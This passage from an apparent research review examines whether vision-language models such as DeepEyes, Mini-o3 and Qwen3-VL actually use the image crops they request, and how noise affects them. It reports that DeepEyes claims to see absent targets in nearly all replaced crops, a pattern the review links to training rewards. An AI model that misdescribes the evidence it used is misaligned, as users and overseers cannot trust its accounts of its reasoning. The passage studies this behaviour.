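Replacing every crop mixes the effect of each crop with everything the model does afterwards. To isolate the effect of a single crop, Wang and colleagues defined Visual Evidence Gain (VEG). It is based on a gap, g, the probability the model gives to the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong option. A gap of 1 means the model gives all the probability to the correct option, and a negative gap means it gives a wrong option a higher probability than the correct one.

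They read the gap before a request, after the request with the real crop, and after the same request with a random crop. To do this, they stop the model's reasoning, insert the marker that opens an answer, and record the probability of each option. Then

VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before) = g_real − g_random

In this invented example, the question asks for the price of the coffee and offers several options.

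| | Probability of 3.80 (correct) | Probability of 8.80 | Gap | Change from before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| After the real crop | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 | +0.55 |
| After a random crop | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 | +0.15 |

The VEG is 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40. The model became a little more confident even when the crop showed a different part of the receipt, and the subtraction removes that part of the rise. Wang and colleagues averaged over three random crops for each request. They report these means for V*:

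| Model | Change with real crop | Change with random crop | VEG | Requests with VEG within 0.01 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

DeepEyes became much more confident in the right answer after a crop, but an irrelevant crop produced a rise 87% as large. Irrelevant crops barely raised Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence.

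Mini-o3's mean VEG is barely higher than DeepEyes's, even though replacing all the crops lowered Mini-o3's score by 64 points. VEG measures only the immediate effect of one crop and leaves out the requests that follow. Mini-o3's drop therefore seems to come mostly from how it behaves after a series of bad crops, which is consistent with the forced-answer results.

A crop can't add much if the model is already nearly certain. The gap was already above 0.95 before 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's requests. For its other requests, the mean VEG was 0.55, compared with 0.10 for DeepEyes and 0.08 for Mini-o3. By this measure, DeepEyes depended on its crops about as much as Mini-o3 on average, but the distributions differed. Among first requests made when the model was not nearly certain, 74% of DeepEyes's crops had almost no effect, compared with 17% of Mini-o3's.

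Relying on a crop can also hurt. In attempts that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, its mean VEG was −0.20, so the real crops moved it away from the right answer compared with random ones. The size of the effect also depends on the questions. On HR-Bench-4K, a test with high-resolution images, the same model's mean VEG was only 0.036.

Wang and colleagues then sorted attempts into groups and found that a "calibrated" minority accounted for most of the benefit of cropping. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this group contained 21% of attempts and contributed 7.6 points, compared with an overall gain of 6.9. This result follows partly from how the group is defined. An attempt counts as calibrated only if the model wasn't already nearly certain of the right answer and at least one crop raised the probability of that answer, so one would expect accuracy in this group to rise.

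### What models write about their crops

Zhao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and elsewhere examined the reasoning after a crop instead of the final answer. On V* questions, they replaced the first crop with either a crop centred on the target or an image without the target. A judge model then read the next reasoning step and recorded whether the model described the target as visible. CodeV was explicitly rewarded in training for cropping the right region, and FaithTwI is Zhao and colleagues' own model.

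| Model | Denied a visible target | Claimed an absent target, random crop | Claimed an absent target, grey image | Claimed an absent target, black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

DeepEyes and CodeV were both close to 50% accurate at telling whether a crop contained the target, but they made opposite errors. DeepEyes claimed to see the target in 98.8% of the random crops that lacked it, while CodeV said it was absent from 87.9% of the crops that contained it. Measuring only one kind of error would make either model look excellent. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 95.6% of the replaced images they checked, so the judge is unlikely to have caused this pattern.

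On about 84% of questions, DeepEyes's final answer matched one it had produced before requesting the crop, which helps explain its false claims. It stated or clearly implied an early answer on 88.0% of questions, and 95.2% of those answers matched the final one. It also directed only 0.7% of its attention to the crop, compared with 7.7% for FaithTwI, although these shares may partly reflect how many visual tokens each crop has.

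The same explanation doesn't work for the other two models, because Pixel Reasoner inferred an answer in advance on only 22% of questions and CodeV on only 8%. A crop may also be useful even when the model says something false about it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, CodeV denied seeing a target that was in its crop, then zoomed in again and answered correctly.

### Coordinates without pixels

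A cited region can affect the answer even if its pixels don't, because the model's request for the region also adds words and coordinates to its input. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) reported an early sign of this in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*. They moved the crops of DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner to the wrong places, keeping the IoU with the original boxes below a threshold such as 0.1. Separately, they had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the written reasoning. Accuracy barely changed with the wrong crops but changed considerably with the mistakes in the text.

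One objection to replacing the crops at test time is that the models trained with real ones and never learned to handle the replacements. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, avoided this problem by removing the crops during training too. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 examples of tool use. One received the requested images, and the other received only a line of text stating that the image output had been skipped. Across six benchmarks, the version without the requested images averaged 71.2%, compared with 69.8% for the version that received them.

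Shao and colleagues conclude that the gain others attribute to the crop comes from the text of the request. However, their results show no overall gain. The original model, answering in a single turn without tools, averaged 73.9% on the same six benchmarks, higher than both trained versions. The experiment shows that the crops were unnecessary in that training set-up, but it provides little evidence about models such as Qwen3-VL-8B, which benefit from cropping.

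Their smaller experiment, also without returned images, gives more useful evidence that coordinates matter. A version trained on both written reasoning and cropping code averaged 73.1% on three benchmarks. The average fell to 66.3% without the code, which contained the coordinates, and to 61.8% without the reasoning. Writing down where the evidence is may therefore help a model answer from the full image.

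Guo and colleagues' results for DeepEyesV2 support the same conclusion. They edited its finished attempts and had it answer again. On real-world images, the correctness of 90.0% of answers stayed the same when they deleted the tool's output but kept the request, and 82.8% stayed the same when they deleted the request but kept the output. They also found that 93% of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools were solved in at least one of two tool-free settings, as were 96% of those Thyme solved with tools. These overlaps are somewhat inflated because each model had two chances to solve a problem without tools.

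Noise could therefore change the answer by changing which region the model cites, even if the model ignores the pixels in that region. If grain in the overview leads the model to write the coordinates of the sandwich's price, which is on the wrong line of the receipt, those coordinates may still bias its answer towards that line.

### How training could produce unused crops

Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training to see when the false claims appeared. At the start, the model claimed to see an absent target in 51.7% of cases, and after 80 steps in every case. Over the same period, its accuracy on V* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. They propose that the training questions became too easy. Once a model can answer from the full image, it earns the reward whether or not it reads the crop, so training no longer encourages it to read crops accurately.

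The reward probably matters as well. According to *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026), DeepEyes received a bonus for using the tool whenever its final answer was correct. This rewards even a useless crop if the answer is right, and Liu and colleagues likewise blame rewards for the presence of crops. Wang and colleagues instead suspect rewards that depend only on the final outcome. However, *Learning to Zoom Efficiently* reports that, without prior training on examples, models rewarded only for accuracy eventually stop cropping, because at first they do worse with the tool than without it. A bonus could keep models cropping after the crops have stopped being useful.

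There is good evidence that training with a crop tool mostly improves abilities other than tool use. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with a reward for correct answers alone, and tested them with and without the tool throughout training. Over 70% of the measured change also appeared without the tool. When they repeated the training without the tool, tool-free accuracy was almost the same (64.4% against 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL, and 67.8% against 68.1% for Qwen3-VL).

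The 70% figure describes what changed during training, not the share of crops that are useless. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B already averaged 61.2% with the tool and 53.0% without it. Ma and colleagues also inspected 99 questions that the trained Qwen2.5-VL model still got wrong after cropping. The crop was wrong in 52 cases. In 37 it contained enough evidence but the model answered incorrectly, and in the other 10 the detail was still hard to make out. Better localisation alone would therefore not have fixed many of these errors.

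Two other proposals try to reward crops only when they help. *TACO* (2026) compares the model's answers before and after a tool call, so that it can penalize misleading calls. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the training questions instead, arguing that a reward for correct answers can teach useful cropping only if the model makes mistakes in training that a second look could correct.

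Zhao and colleagues' remedy combines both approaches. At each stage of training, they kept only questions on which the correct crop raised the current model's accuracy by at least a set amount. They also rewarded the model for answering without tools when it could do so reliably. Before this, they trained it on 1,000 worked examples, including some of noticing that a crop had missed the target. The resulting model, FaithTwI, correctly judged whether the target was present in 94.5% of the replaced crops. On HR-Bench-8K, it scored 77.3% with the tool and 71.5% without it, so its crops contributed to its answers.

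The remedy works, but it only partly supports the proposed cause. Accuracy at judging crops was still 91.9% without the question selection and the reward for tool-free answers, but it fell to 51.9% without the worked examples. Without those examples, the model reported absent targets as present 96.3% of the time, despite training on the selected questions. The worked examples directly show how to describe a crop and report whether it contains the target, so they probably account for most of the improvement in what the model writes. The evidence is stronger that question selection makes crops useful for answering, since removing it along with the tool-free reward lowered the HR-Bench-8K score from 77.3% to 71.9%.

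### What this means for noisy images

Noise in the content of DeepEyes's crops should cause almost no additional loss of accuracy. If a whole photograph is grainy, DeepEyes should lose about as much accuracy with cropping as without, because nearly all the loss would come from noise in the overview. But a legible crop wouldn't improve its accuracy either.

Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models are vulnerable to misleading crops and to the overhead of repeated requests. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro probably are too, since blurring their crops in *VisualNeedle* removed nearly all the benefit of the crops' content. The models that Xu and colleagues tested also seem to use their crops, because damaging the crop as well as the image lowered accuracy in every comparison with ordinary corruptions.

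The replacement tests can't show how much harm noise in a photograph would do. A random crop or a black image usually contains none of the evidence, but a grainy crop of the right region usually contains some. The grainy crop is also less obviously faulty, so the model might not make the long series of repeated requests.

The full image also stayed clean in these tests. On V*, all six models scored at least 80% with cropping off, so they could often do without a crop. Noise in the full image would make that harder and could make some models depend more on their crops. Qwen3-VL-8B's crops had by far the most influence when the model was unsure beforehand, and a noisy full image should leave it unsure more often. But a model may not respond to the noise at all. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found that in six models, changes to the image affected the vision encoder but often had no effect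 on the written answer.

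## How a second look can correct an error

Suppose a model misreads the price of a coffee as 8.80 instead of 3.80 because the photo of the receipt is grainy. A second look can correct the error only if it gives the model evidence it lacked before, such as more pixels for each digit. The model also needs some sign that its first reading may be wrong, or it has no reason to change its answer. Finally, it has to look more closely at the coffee's price rather than at another part of the receipt.

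A model that doubts its readings will sometimes doubt correct ones too. Let A be the accuracy of the first answer. When that answer is wrong, the model detects the mistake with probability d and then corrects it with probability c. When the answer is right, the model raises a false alarm with probability f and then switches to a wrong answer with probability h. Checking changes accuracy by

(1 − A)dc − Afh

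In an invented example, d is 0.6, f is 0.1, and c and h are both 0.5. If noise lowers A from 0.9 to 0.6, checking lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on clean images and raises it by 9 on noisy ones. The model would look more robust simply because noise leaves more mistakes to correct. But noise probably also makes mistakes harder to detect and correct. If it halved both d and c, the gain on noisy images would be zero.

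### Why repeated looks at one image help so little

Suppose a model estimates some quantity from an image m times. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the average is

(1/m²)[mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²] = σ²[r + (1 − r)/m]

More looks shrink the second term, which comes from errors the looks don't share. They can't reduce the first term, because every look contains the shared error. The table gives the variance of the average as a multiple of the variance of one look.

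| Correlation | 4 looks | 32 looks | Unlimited looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

If the errors from different looks have a correlation of 0.8, four looks are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more looks can't raise that above 1.25. At a correlation of 0.2, four looks are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones.

Errors in reading an overview and a crop of the same photograph are probably highly correlated, because the two images share the same grain and encoder. Xu and colleagues used Grounding DINO to add regions automatically, so a second look doesn't depend on a sign that something is wrong, but every region still comes from the same photograph.

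A model usually chooses between answers instead of averaging numbers, so the nearest equivalent is to sample several chains of reasoning and take a vote. Suppose 3.80 and 8.80 are the only candidates, and each chain independently reads the same photograph correctly with probability 0.6. The majority of 31 chains will be right about 87% of the time. If the grain lowers the probability to 0.4, the majority will be right only about 13% of the time, which is much worse than a single chain. Voting removes the randomness in how the model writes its chains, but it leaves the damage to the image and strengthens whichever reading the model already favours.

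### Can a model tell that something is wrong?

In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can diagnose faulty reasoning about an image. They had GPT-5 write 10,000 reasoning chains with one mistake each, and kept 1,997 after human experts checked them. In 636 of these, the mistake is a misreading of the image. In the others, it is misapplied knowledge, a misunderstanding of the question or bad reasoning. The models had to name the type of mistake, first when told there was one and then with "no error" as an additional option.

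| Model | Told of a mistake | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 66.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.0% | 55.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 59.3% | 50.4% |

Human experts scored between 76% and 90% when told of a mistake, and random choice scored 23%. Newer models may well do better than those in the table.

The task is harder than it needs to be to test correction, because a model can recheck a price without knowing what type of mistake it made. It is also easier in one way, because every chain contained a mistake. A model that always reported a mistake would not be penalized, so the test can't be used to estimate f. The models were also judging work that wasn't their own. They may find their own mistakes harder to reject, since Zhao and colleagues at Apple found that models were less able to disregard a false chain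 of thought than a false caption.

In a follow-up test, Shi and colleagues took 200 chains that each model had diagnosed correctly and 200 that it hadn't, then asked the model the original questions. Each model was significantly more accurate on the questions whose chains it had diagnosed correctly. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that detecting a mistake draws on the same abilities as avoiding it. If grain makes a 3 look like an 8 when the model first reads the price, the digit will probably still look like an 8 when the model checks it.

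A model should be able to detect a bad crop more easily than a misreading. The Qwen3-VL models often rejected crops that were blank or showed the wrong place, as the previous section described. A crop that shows the right line but has an illegible digit gives a much weaker sign that something is wrong.

### Choosing among chains by their uncertainty

*Reliable Thinking with Images* uses a model's own uncertainty as the sign that something has gone wrong. At each point in a chain, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text. Their entropy is high when many continuations seem about equally likely. The method averages the highest entropies in the text that requests crops, giving U₁, and does the same for the final reasoning, giving U₂. It discards the chains in the most uncertain 40% on either measure. Each remaining chain votes for its answer with the weight

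exp[max(U₁ − U₂, 0) / (τ(U₁ + U₂))]

where τ is a constant. A chain therefore counts for more if the model became more certain after receiving its crops, as one would expect when a crop shows the evidence.

The choice of τ strongly affects a chain's weight. If U₁ is 1.2 and U₂ is 0.4, the weight is 1.6 with τ = 1, the setting for the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL, and 148 with τ = 0.1, the setting for the "thinking" version. A chain with a weight of 148 would outvote all the others if their uncertainty had not fallen, so with a low τ the procedure can come close to picking a single chain.

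The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with up to 32 chains per question. Each figure is the mean of the benchmark's two halves.

| Method | V* | HR-Bench-4K |
|---|---|---|
| The model without voting | 76.0% | 70.2% |
| Plain majority vote | 78.8% | 75.3% |
| Full method without the two-stage filter | 80.8% | 77.1% |
| Full method without the weighted vote | 81.9% | 77.9% |
| Full method | 83.4% | 78.6% |

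On V*, the full method answered nine more of the 191 questions correctly than plain voting did. Filtering and weighting each helped, though differences of two or three questions could be chance. The method also stops early when the chains agree, so it generated about 61% less text than 32 complete chains would have, which is still roughly as much as 12 chains.

Some of the improvement may come from more accurate image regions. On the reasoning questions of TreeBench, a benchmark that supplies correct boxes, the chains that passed the filter had a mean IoU of 40.8%, compared with 37.8% under plain voting. Accuracy was 32.8% without voting, 30.9% with plain voting and 37.1% with the filter. Plain voting can lower accuracy when a model favours the wrong answer on many questions.

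But the largest improvement over plain voting was on LogicVista, a general test of reasoning, where accuracy rose from 46.4% to 61.7%. Finding small details matters much less on that test, so much of the benefit probably comes from selecting confident reasoning of any kind. The ablations, which remove parts of the method to measure their effects, don't include a version that ignores the crop requests, so they can't isolate the contribution of grounding.

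The "noise" in this study consists of mistakes in the chains, and the images are all clean. With a damaged image, the method should help most when the model is uncertain between two readings and some chains happen to contain the right one. It should help much less when the model confidently reads an 8 in every chain. The filter compares chains only with others for the same question, so it keeps some of them even when all are unreliable.

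*Reliable Thinking with Images* identifies DRIM, a 2025 method, as the work most closely related to its own. DRIM uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reflect better on its own steps while it works with an image. Developers could combine the two methods, since DRIM changes the training and the voting method changes only what happens after training.

### Recovering from a wrong box

After a model detects a bad box, it still has to find a better one. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes*, trained a model to do this and tested it on street scenes. Their benchmark, AD²-Bench, has about 10,000 photographs and 70,000 questions, and covers rain, snow, fog, sandstorms and darkness. These conditions were present when the photographs were taken, so the test is more realistic than one that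 adds blur with software. However, the photographs have no clean copies, so nobody can calculate the relative drop on matched images.

The EGVOR model is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It writes the coordinates of a box in the image, describes what is inside and continues reasoning, without receiving a crop of that region. Wei and colleagues first trained it on 40,000 worked reasoning chains. In 5,000 of these, they inserted a wrong box, followed by text that rejects it and gives the right one.

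Reinforcement learning on another 40,000 questions followed, with a reward for accurate boxes. IoU makes a poor reward at this stage because it is zero for any box that misses the target, however close it comes. The training instead used a score based on distance:

score = exp(−W/C)

W² = (distance between centres)² + (difference in width / 2)² + (difference in height / 2)²

The constant C sets the scale. The receipt's price box is 60 pixels wide and 20 tall. If C is 100, a box of the same size centred 30 pixels lower scores 0.74, while one centred 600 pixels lower scores 0.002. Both have an IoU of zero, but the distance score lets the training process distinguish the closer mistake from the farther one.

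The next table shows how the results changed as Wei and colleagues added each part of the training.

| Training so far | AD²-Bench score | TreeBench accuracy | TreeBench mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.0 | 37.0% | not given |
| Worked chains | 59.6 | 40.9% | 24.4% |
| Reward for correct answers | 61.2 | 40.2% | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate boxes | 65.5 | 49.9% | 43.8% |
| Reward for accurate descriptions | 66.1 | 50.8% | 44.2% |
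| Reward for varied reasoning | 67.7 | 51.3% | 45.0% |

The box reward accounts for 4.3 of the 12.7 points gained on AD²-Bench, about a third, and for 9.7 of the 14.3 points gained on TreeBench. This is good evidence that teaching a model where to look improves its answers. The share on AD²-Bench may be a little too high for ordinary questions, because two of the benchmark's tasks ask directly for locations and boxes. Some training images also came from nuScenes, a driving dataset that supplied test images.

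The rest of the gain need not come from grounding. DeepEyes, which also started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 63.8 on AD²-Bench without this training. Replacing its crops on V* hardly changed its accuracy, so its 8.8-point lead over the original model probably comes mostly from other abilities that its training improved. EGVOR may have benefited in the same way. A fair comparison would train a second model on the same questions with chains written only in words. The only text-only comparison Wei and colleagues report is prompting the original model for a textual chain, which raised its score from 55.0 to 57.5.

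The results also do not show that EGVOR learned to recover from wrong boxes. No ablation removes only the 5,000 recovery examples, so the effect of those examples is unknown. The inserted boxes were also random distractors, which are probably easier to reject than the mistakes that noise would cause. For example, a box around the wrong car in fog may look more reasonable than a box around an empty stretch of road.

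Better boxes don't guarantee better answers. One version of the training rewarded correct answers and boxes that covered the relevant objects, but didn't penalise boxes for including anything else. Mean IoU on TreeBench reached 77.9%, but accuracy fell to 1.1%. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the model drawing boxes around nearly the whole image, which let in too much background. This explanation is unconvincing, because the original model received the whole image without any boxes and scored 37.0%. A box around the whole image would also have a low IoU with a small object. The training may have damaged the model's answers in some other way.

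The comparison between clear and bad weather used the models' uncertainty instead of their accuracy. The original model's average entropy was 0.59 in clear weather and 1.03 in bad weather, while EGVOR's was 0.76 and 1.04. Wei and colleagues interpret EGVOR's smaller rise as greater robustness. But the two models were about equally uncertain in bad weather, and EGVOR's rise was smaller only because it was less certain in clear weather. EGVOR answers more questions correctly on difficult photographs, but this comparison doesn't show that bad weather affects it less.

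### Naming the damage before answering

Robust-R1, the model that Tang and colleagues trained with a frozen encoder, first names the type and severity of the damage to an image. It then describes how the damage affects the image, reasons as if the image were clean, and answers. It doesn't choose regions at any step. In principle, this process could help a model discount details that the damage might have created.

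To produce training examples, Tang and colleagues applied 16 kinds of damage to photographs and had GPT-4o write the chains. GPT-4o had the correct answer throughout and the clean photograph when it described the effects of the damage, so the chains could include details that were illegible in the damaged copy. A model trained on such chains may learn to fill gaps with plausible guesses. For the receipt, it might write that the blurred price is 3.80 because coffee often costs about that much. Such guesses can raise accuracy without improving how the model reads the image.

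Tang and colleagues' results don't support their claim that accuracy falls markedly less for Robust-R1 than for the models they compared it with. The table compares Robust-R1 with its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on clean images and on images damaged at full strength.

| Benchmark | Original model | Drop | Robust-R1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMB | 80.6% → 74.5% | 6.1 points | 81.4% → 75.4% | 6.1 points |
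| MMStar | 54.7% → 48.7% | 6.1 points | 56.9% → 49.5% | 7.3 points |
| RealWorldQA | 65.2% → 60.7% | 4.6 points | 67.7% → 63.3% | 4.5 points |

Robust-R1 was somewhat more accurate throughout, but its accuracy fell about as much as the original model's on two benchmarks and more on the third. Gemma3-4B, another model in the comparison, lost only 1.9 points on MMMB, though it started from 71.0%.

The ablations used R-Bench, a set of questions and captioning tasks with damaged images. The original model scored 0.485 overall, Robust-R1 scored 0.502, and a version trained without the reasoning chains scored 0.447. Tang and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning is essential. However, about three fifths of the difference between the two trained versions comes from captioning, and they scored almost the same on open questions. The chains mattered for multiple-choice questions at the highest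 severity, where the model scored 0.610 with them and 0.476 without. But the original model scored 0.573 on those questions, so most of that difference arose because training without chains lowered the score.

There is a little evidence that identifying the damage helps. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded only accurate naming of the damage and a suitable length, not correct answers, yet it raised the overall score from 0.489 to 0.502. Without the reward for naming the damage, the score was 0.488. These gains are small, and none can come from grounding because the model uses no regions.

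*Stop Reasoning!* (2024), an early study, found that written reasoning that doesn't refer to specific image regions also gave models some protection against adversarial attacks. But an attack that also suppressed the reasoning removed much of this protection.

### Undoing the damage

A second look corrects errors most clearly when software can undo a change to the image, such as a rotation. In *Thinking with Programming Vision*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained models called CodeVision to write short programs that rotate, flip or crop their images. An upside-down receipt contains all the information of an upright one, but models read it much less accurately, so turning it upright makes more of that information usable.

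The next table shows accuracy on OCRBench, a test of reading text. Accuracy on the altered images is the mean over five changes: rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and horizontal and vertical flips.

| Model | Original images | Altered images | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% | 49.9% | 42% |
| CodeVision-7B, trained from it | 87.2% | 70.6% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 86.6% | 49.5% | 43% |
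| CodeVision-32B, trained from it | 87.8% | 77.8% | 11% |

Accuracy on the original images barely changed, so the improvement is specific to the altered ones. This is much better evidence of reduced sensitivity than the results for EGVOR or Robust-R1.

Detecting the problem was the main difficulty, since a program can easily rotate an image. Guo and colleagues altered each of 200 images in one of five ways and asked several models to identify the change. People identified it every time, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest models, did poorly.

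Two-stage training raised the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on vertically flipped text from 17.0% to 35.8% after about 5,000 worked examples, and then to 67.4% after reinforcement learning. Some of the worked examples contained failed operations that the model had to correct. The reinforcement learning included a reward for choosing the right operation, but accuracy still reached 61.5% without that reward.

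All the trained versions could use the tools, so these results don't show how much of the gain required them. A model trained on many rotated images might learn to read them without rotating them back. Guo and colleagues write that crop tools often add only 2 to 5% to accuracy, and that reinforcement learning without tools can match this. Rotation may be different. The fairest comparison would be with a model trained on the same images without tools.

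A grounded step involves choosing a region, so rotating a whole image doesn't count as one. Grounding plays a larger part in MVToolBench, the harder test that Guo and colleagues built. Many of its questions concern words that cover less than 0.01% of the image, and each image is rotated or flipped. A model usually has to correct the orientation, find the word and enlarge it. CodeVision-7B scored 60.1%, compared with 18.1% for its base model and 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results don't show how much cropping and rotating each contributed.

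CodeVision can recover from its mistakes. In one example, it flipped an image that needed rotating, detected that the result was still wrong and rotated it instead. But a version trained without penalties for needless operations rotated one image correctly, then kept rotating it and failed the task. On V*, where the images were already upright, CodeVision-7B scored 83.7% with the penalties and 71.2% without them. The original model scored 74.6%, so training a model to correct images can make it less accurate if the training is done poorly.

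The models also began to blur images and adjust their brightness, contrast and sharpness, although the reinforcement learning data didn't require these operations. Guo and colleagues give examples but don't measure accuracy on grainy or low-contrast images. Whether these operations could help depends on what information the damage has destroyed.

The harshest low-contrast setting that Xu and colleagues used keeps 5% of the original contrast, which squeezes the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image into about 13. A program can stretch the range again, and black digits on white paper will come back almost intact. But a faint pencil mark that differed from the paper by only a few levels may have merged with it, and stretching can't bring it back. If the camera added grain after the contrast was lost, as it might in fog, stretching the range by a factor of 20 would also multiply the grain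 by 20.

Grain alone is harder to undo. A slight blur would average neighbouring pixels, which might help an encoder that can't do this itself, but it would also soften the edges of the digits. If the difference between a 3 and an 8 is only a few pixels wide, the blur may remove it along with the grain.

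## Experiments that would separate the explanations

When Xu and colleagues damaged a photograph, they may have changed the overview, the crop and the model's choice of region all at once. The larger relative drop with crops might come from any of these changes. An experimenter who controls the cropping program can make them one at a time and add controls for written mistakes, guessing and chance. Other groups have already run many parts of such an experiment, mostly on clean or shrunken images.

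### Damaging the image, the crop and the choice of region separately

The core experiment varies whether the full image is clean or noisy, whether the crop is clean or noisy, and whether the model chose the crop's region from the clean or the noisy image. For each question, the model first chooses one box from the clean image and one from the noisy image, and the experimenter saves both. The model then answers the question under all eight combinations, using the saved box that each combination requires. The accuracies below are invented.

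| Full image | Crop | Region chosen from | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean image | 80% | |
| Noisy | Clean | Clean image | 76% | 4 points |
| Clean | Noisy | Clean image | 72% | 8 points |
| Clean | Clean | Noisy image | 74% | 6 points |
| Noisy | Noisy | Clean image | 64% | 16 points |
| Noisy | Clean | Noisy image | 68% | 12 points |
| Clean | Noisy | Noisy image | 68% | 12 points |
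| Noisy | Noisy | Noisy image | 58% | 22 points |

Only the first and last rows occur in ordinary use. The three single changes cost 4, 8 and 6 points, which leaves 4 of the 22 points to interactions:

22 = 4 + 8 + 6 + 4

Noise in both views lowers the score by 16 points instead of the expected 12, because a model with one clean view can use it to make up for the noisy one. Combining a noisy full image with a region chosen from the noisy image lowers the score by 2 points more than expected, for a similar reason. Combining a noisy crop with a region chosen from the noisy image lowers it by 2 points less than expected, because noise does no further harm to a crop that has missed the price. These interactions add up to 4 points, so this example has no separate three-way effect.

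Running only some of the conditions could be misleading. Starting from the fully noisy case, cleaning either the full image or the crop alone recovers 10 points, and using the region from the clean image recovers 6. The full image then seems to matter as much as the crop, but starting from the clean case, it seems to matter half as much. Splitting each interaction equally between its two causes gives 7 points to the full image, 9 to the crop and 6 to the region, for a total of 22.

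The experiment also needs to measure accuracy when the model answers directly on the clean and noisy images. If that accuracy falls by 10 points with noise, the extra drop with crops is 12 points.

Xu and colleagues' supplementary experiment on LLaVA-1.5 and VisCoT covers part of this design but lacks a condition where the region is chosen from the clean image. *VisualNeedle* tests an extreme version of the table's third row, using black crops instead of noisy ones, on nine models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3-VL-8B would be a good open model for the full design because its answers depend on its crops. DeepEyes would be a useful check because its answers hardly depend on its crops. If noise in the crop alone lowered its accuracy much, something in the set-up would probably be wrong.

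### What each explanation predicts

The next table shows the expected result if one explanation accounts for nearly everything. Gains and losses are relative to the fully noisy condition, and the extra drop is the drop with crops minus the drop with direct answering. A dash means there is no clear prediction.

| Test | Shared encoder | Wrong region | Written errors | More to lose | Region unused | Second look corrects |
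|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region from the clean image, all pixels noisy | Little gain | Large gain | Little gain | – | No gain | Little gain |
| Clean crop, everything else noisy | Large gain | Little gain | Little gain | – | No gain | Some gain |
| Random crop in place of the region | Small loss | Small loss | Small loss | – | No loss | Large loss |
| Text from the noisy run, clean pixels | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy stays low | – | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy recovers |
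| Fresh noise in the crop | Gain if the grain causes the error | Little gain | Little gain | – | No gain | Some gain |
| Robust encoder, same language model | Extra drop shrinks | Shrinks if boxes improve | Shrinks if misreadings fall | – | No extra drop | – |
| Blind accuracy subtracted | Extra drop remains | Extra drop remains | Extra drop remains | Extra drop disappears | No extra drop | Crops lose less |

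"More to lose" explains how the measured loss looks, so only the last row tests it. The robust encoder alone doesn't separate the explanations well, because better features could improve the boxes, the descriptions and the final reading at once. The results will probably reflect a mixture of explanations, in which case the sizes of the effects matter more than their directions.

### Written mistakes

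A fourth switch tests whether mistakes in the model's text lower its accuracy. The experimenter takes what the model wrote about the noisy photograph, removes any coordinates, and has the model continue from that text with the clean photograph and a newly chosen crop. If accuracy stays low, the text is causing the errors. The opposite swap, which adds text from a clean run to a noisy one, is less useful because that text often contains the answer.

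Zhao and colleagues at Apple came close to this by inserting false statements beside clean images, although they wrote the mistakes themselves. They also tested whether false text moves a model's boxes by asking models to draw a box around a described object after reading that it was on the wrong side of the picture. The accuracy of SpaceR, one of the open models they tested, fell by a relative 39% when the false statement was a caption and 80% when it was the start of the model's own reasoning. An earlier sentence could therefore cause a model to choose the wrong box in a noisy image. In the core experiment, the text before the crop should stay the same when the box changes. Otherwise, the measured effect of switching regions will include some of the effect of the text.

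*VBVR-Pro* (2026) compared damage to text with damage to images in models that generate pictures as reasoning steps. Removing or falsifying the written steps lowered performance moderately, while removing the intermediate picture or adding strong noise to it lowered performance much more. This suggests that the pictures mattered more, but it is unclear whether strong noise and a false sentence are equally severe. The models also generated these pictures themselves rather than using crops.

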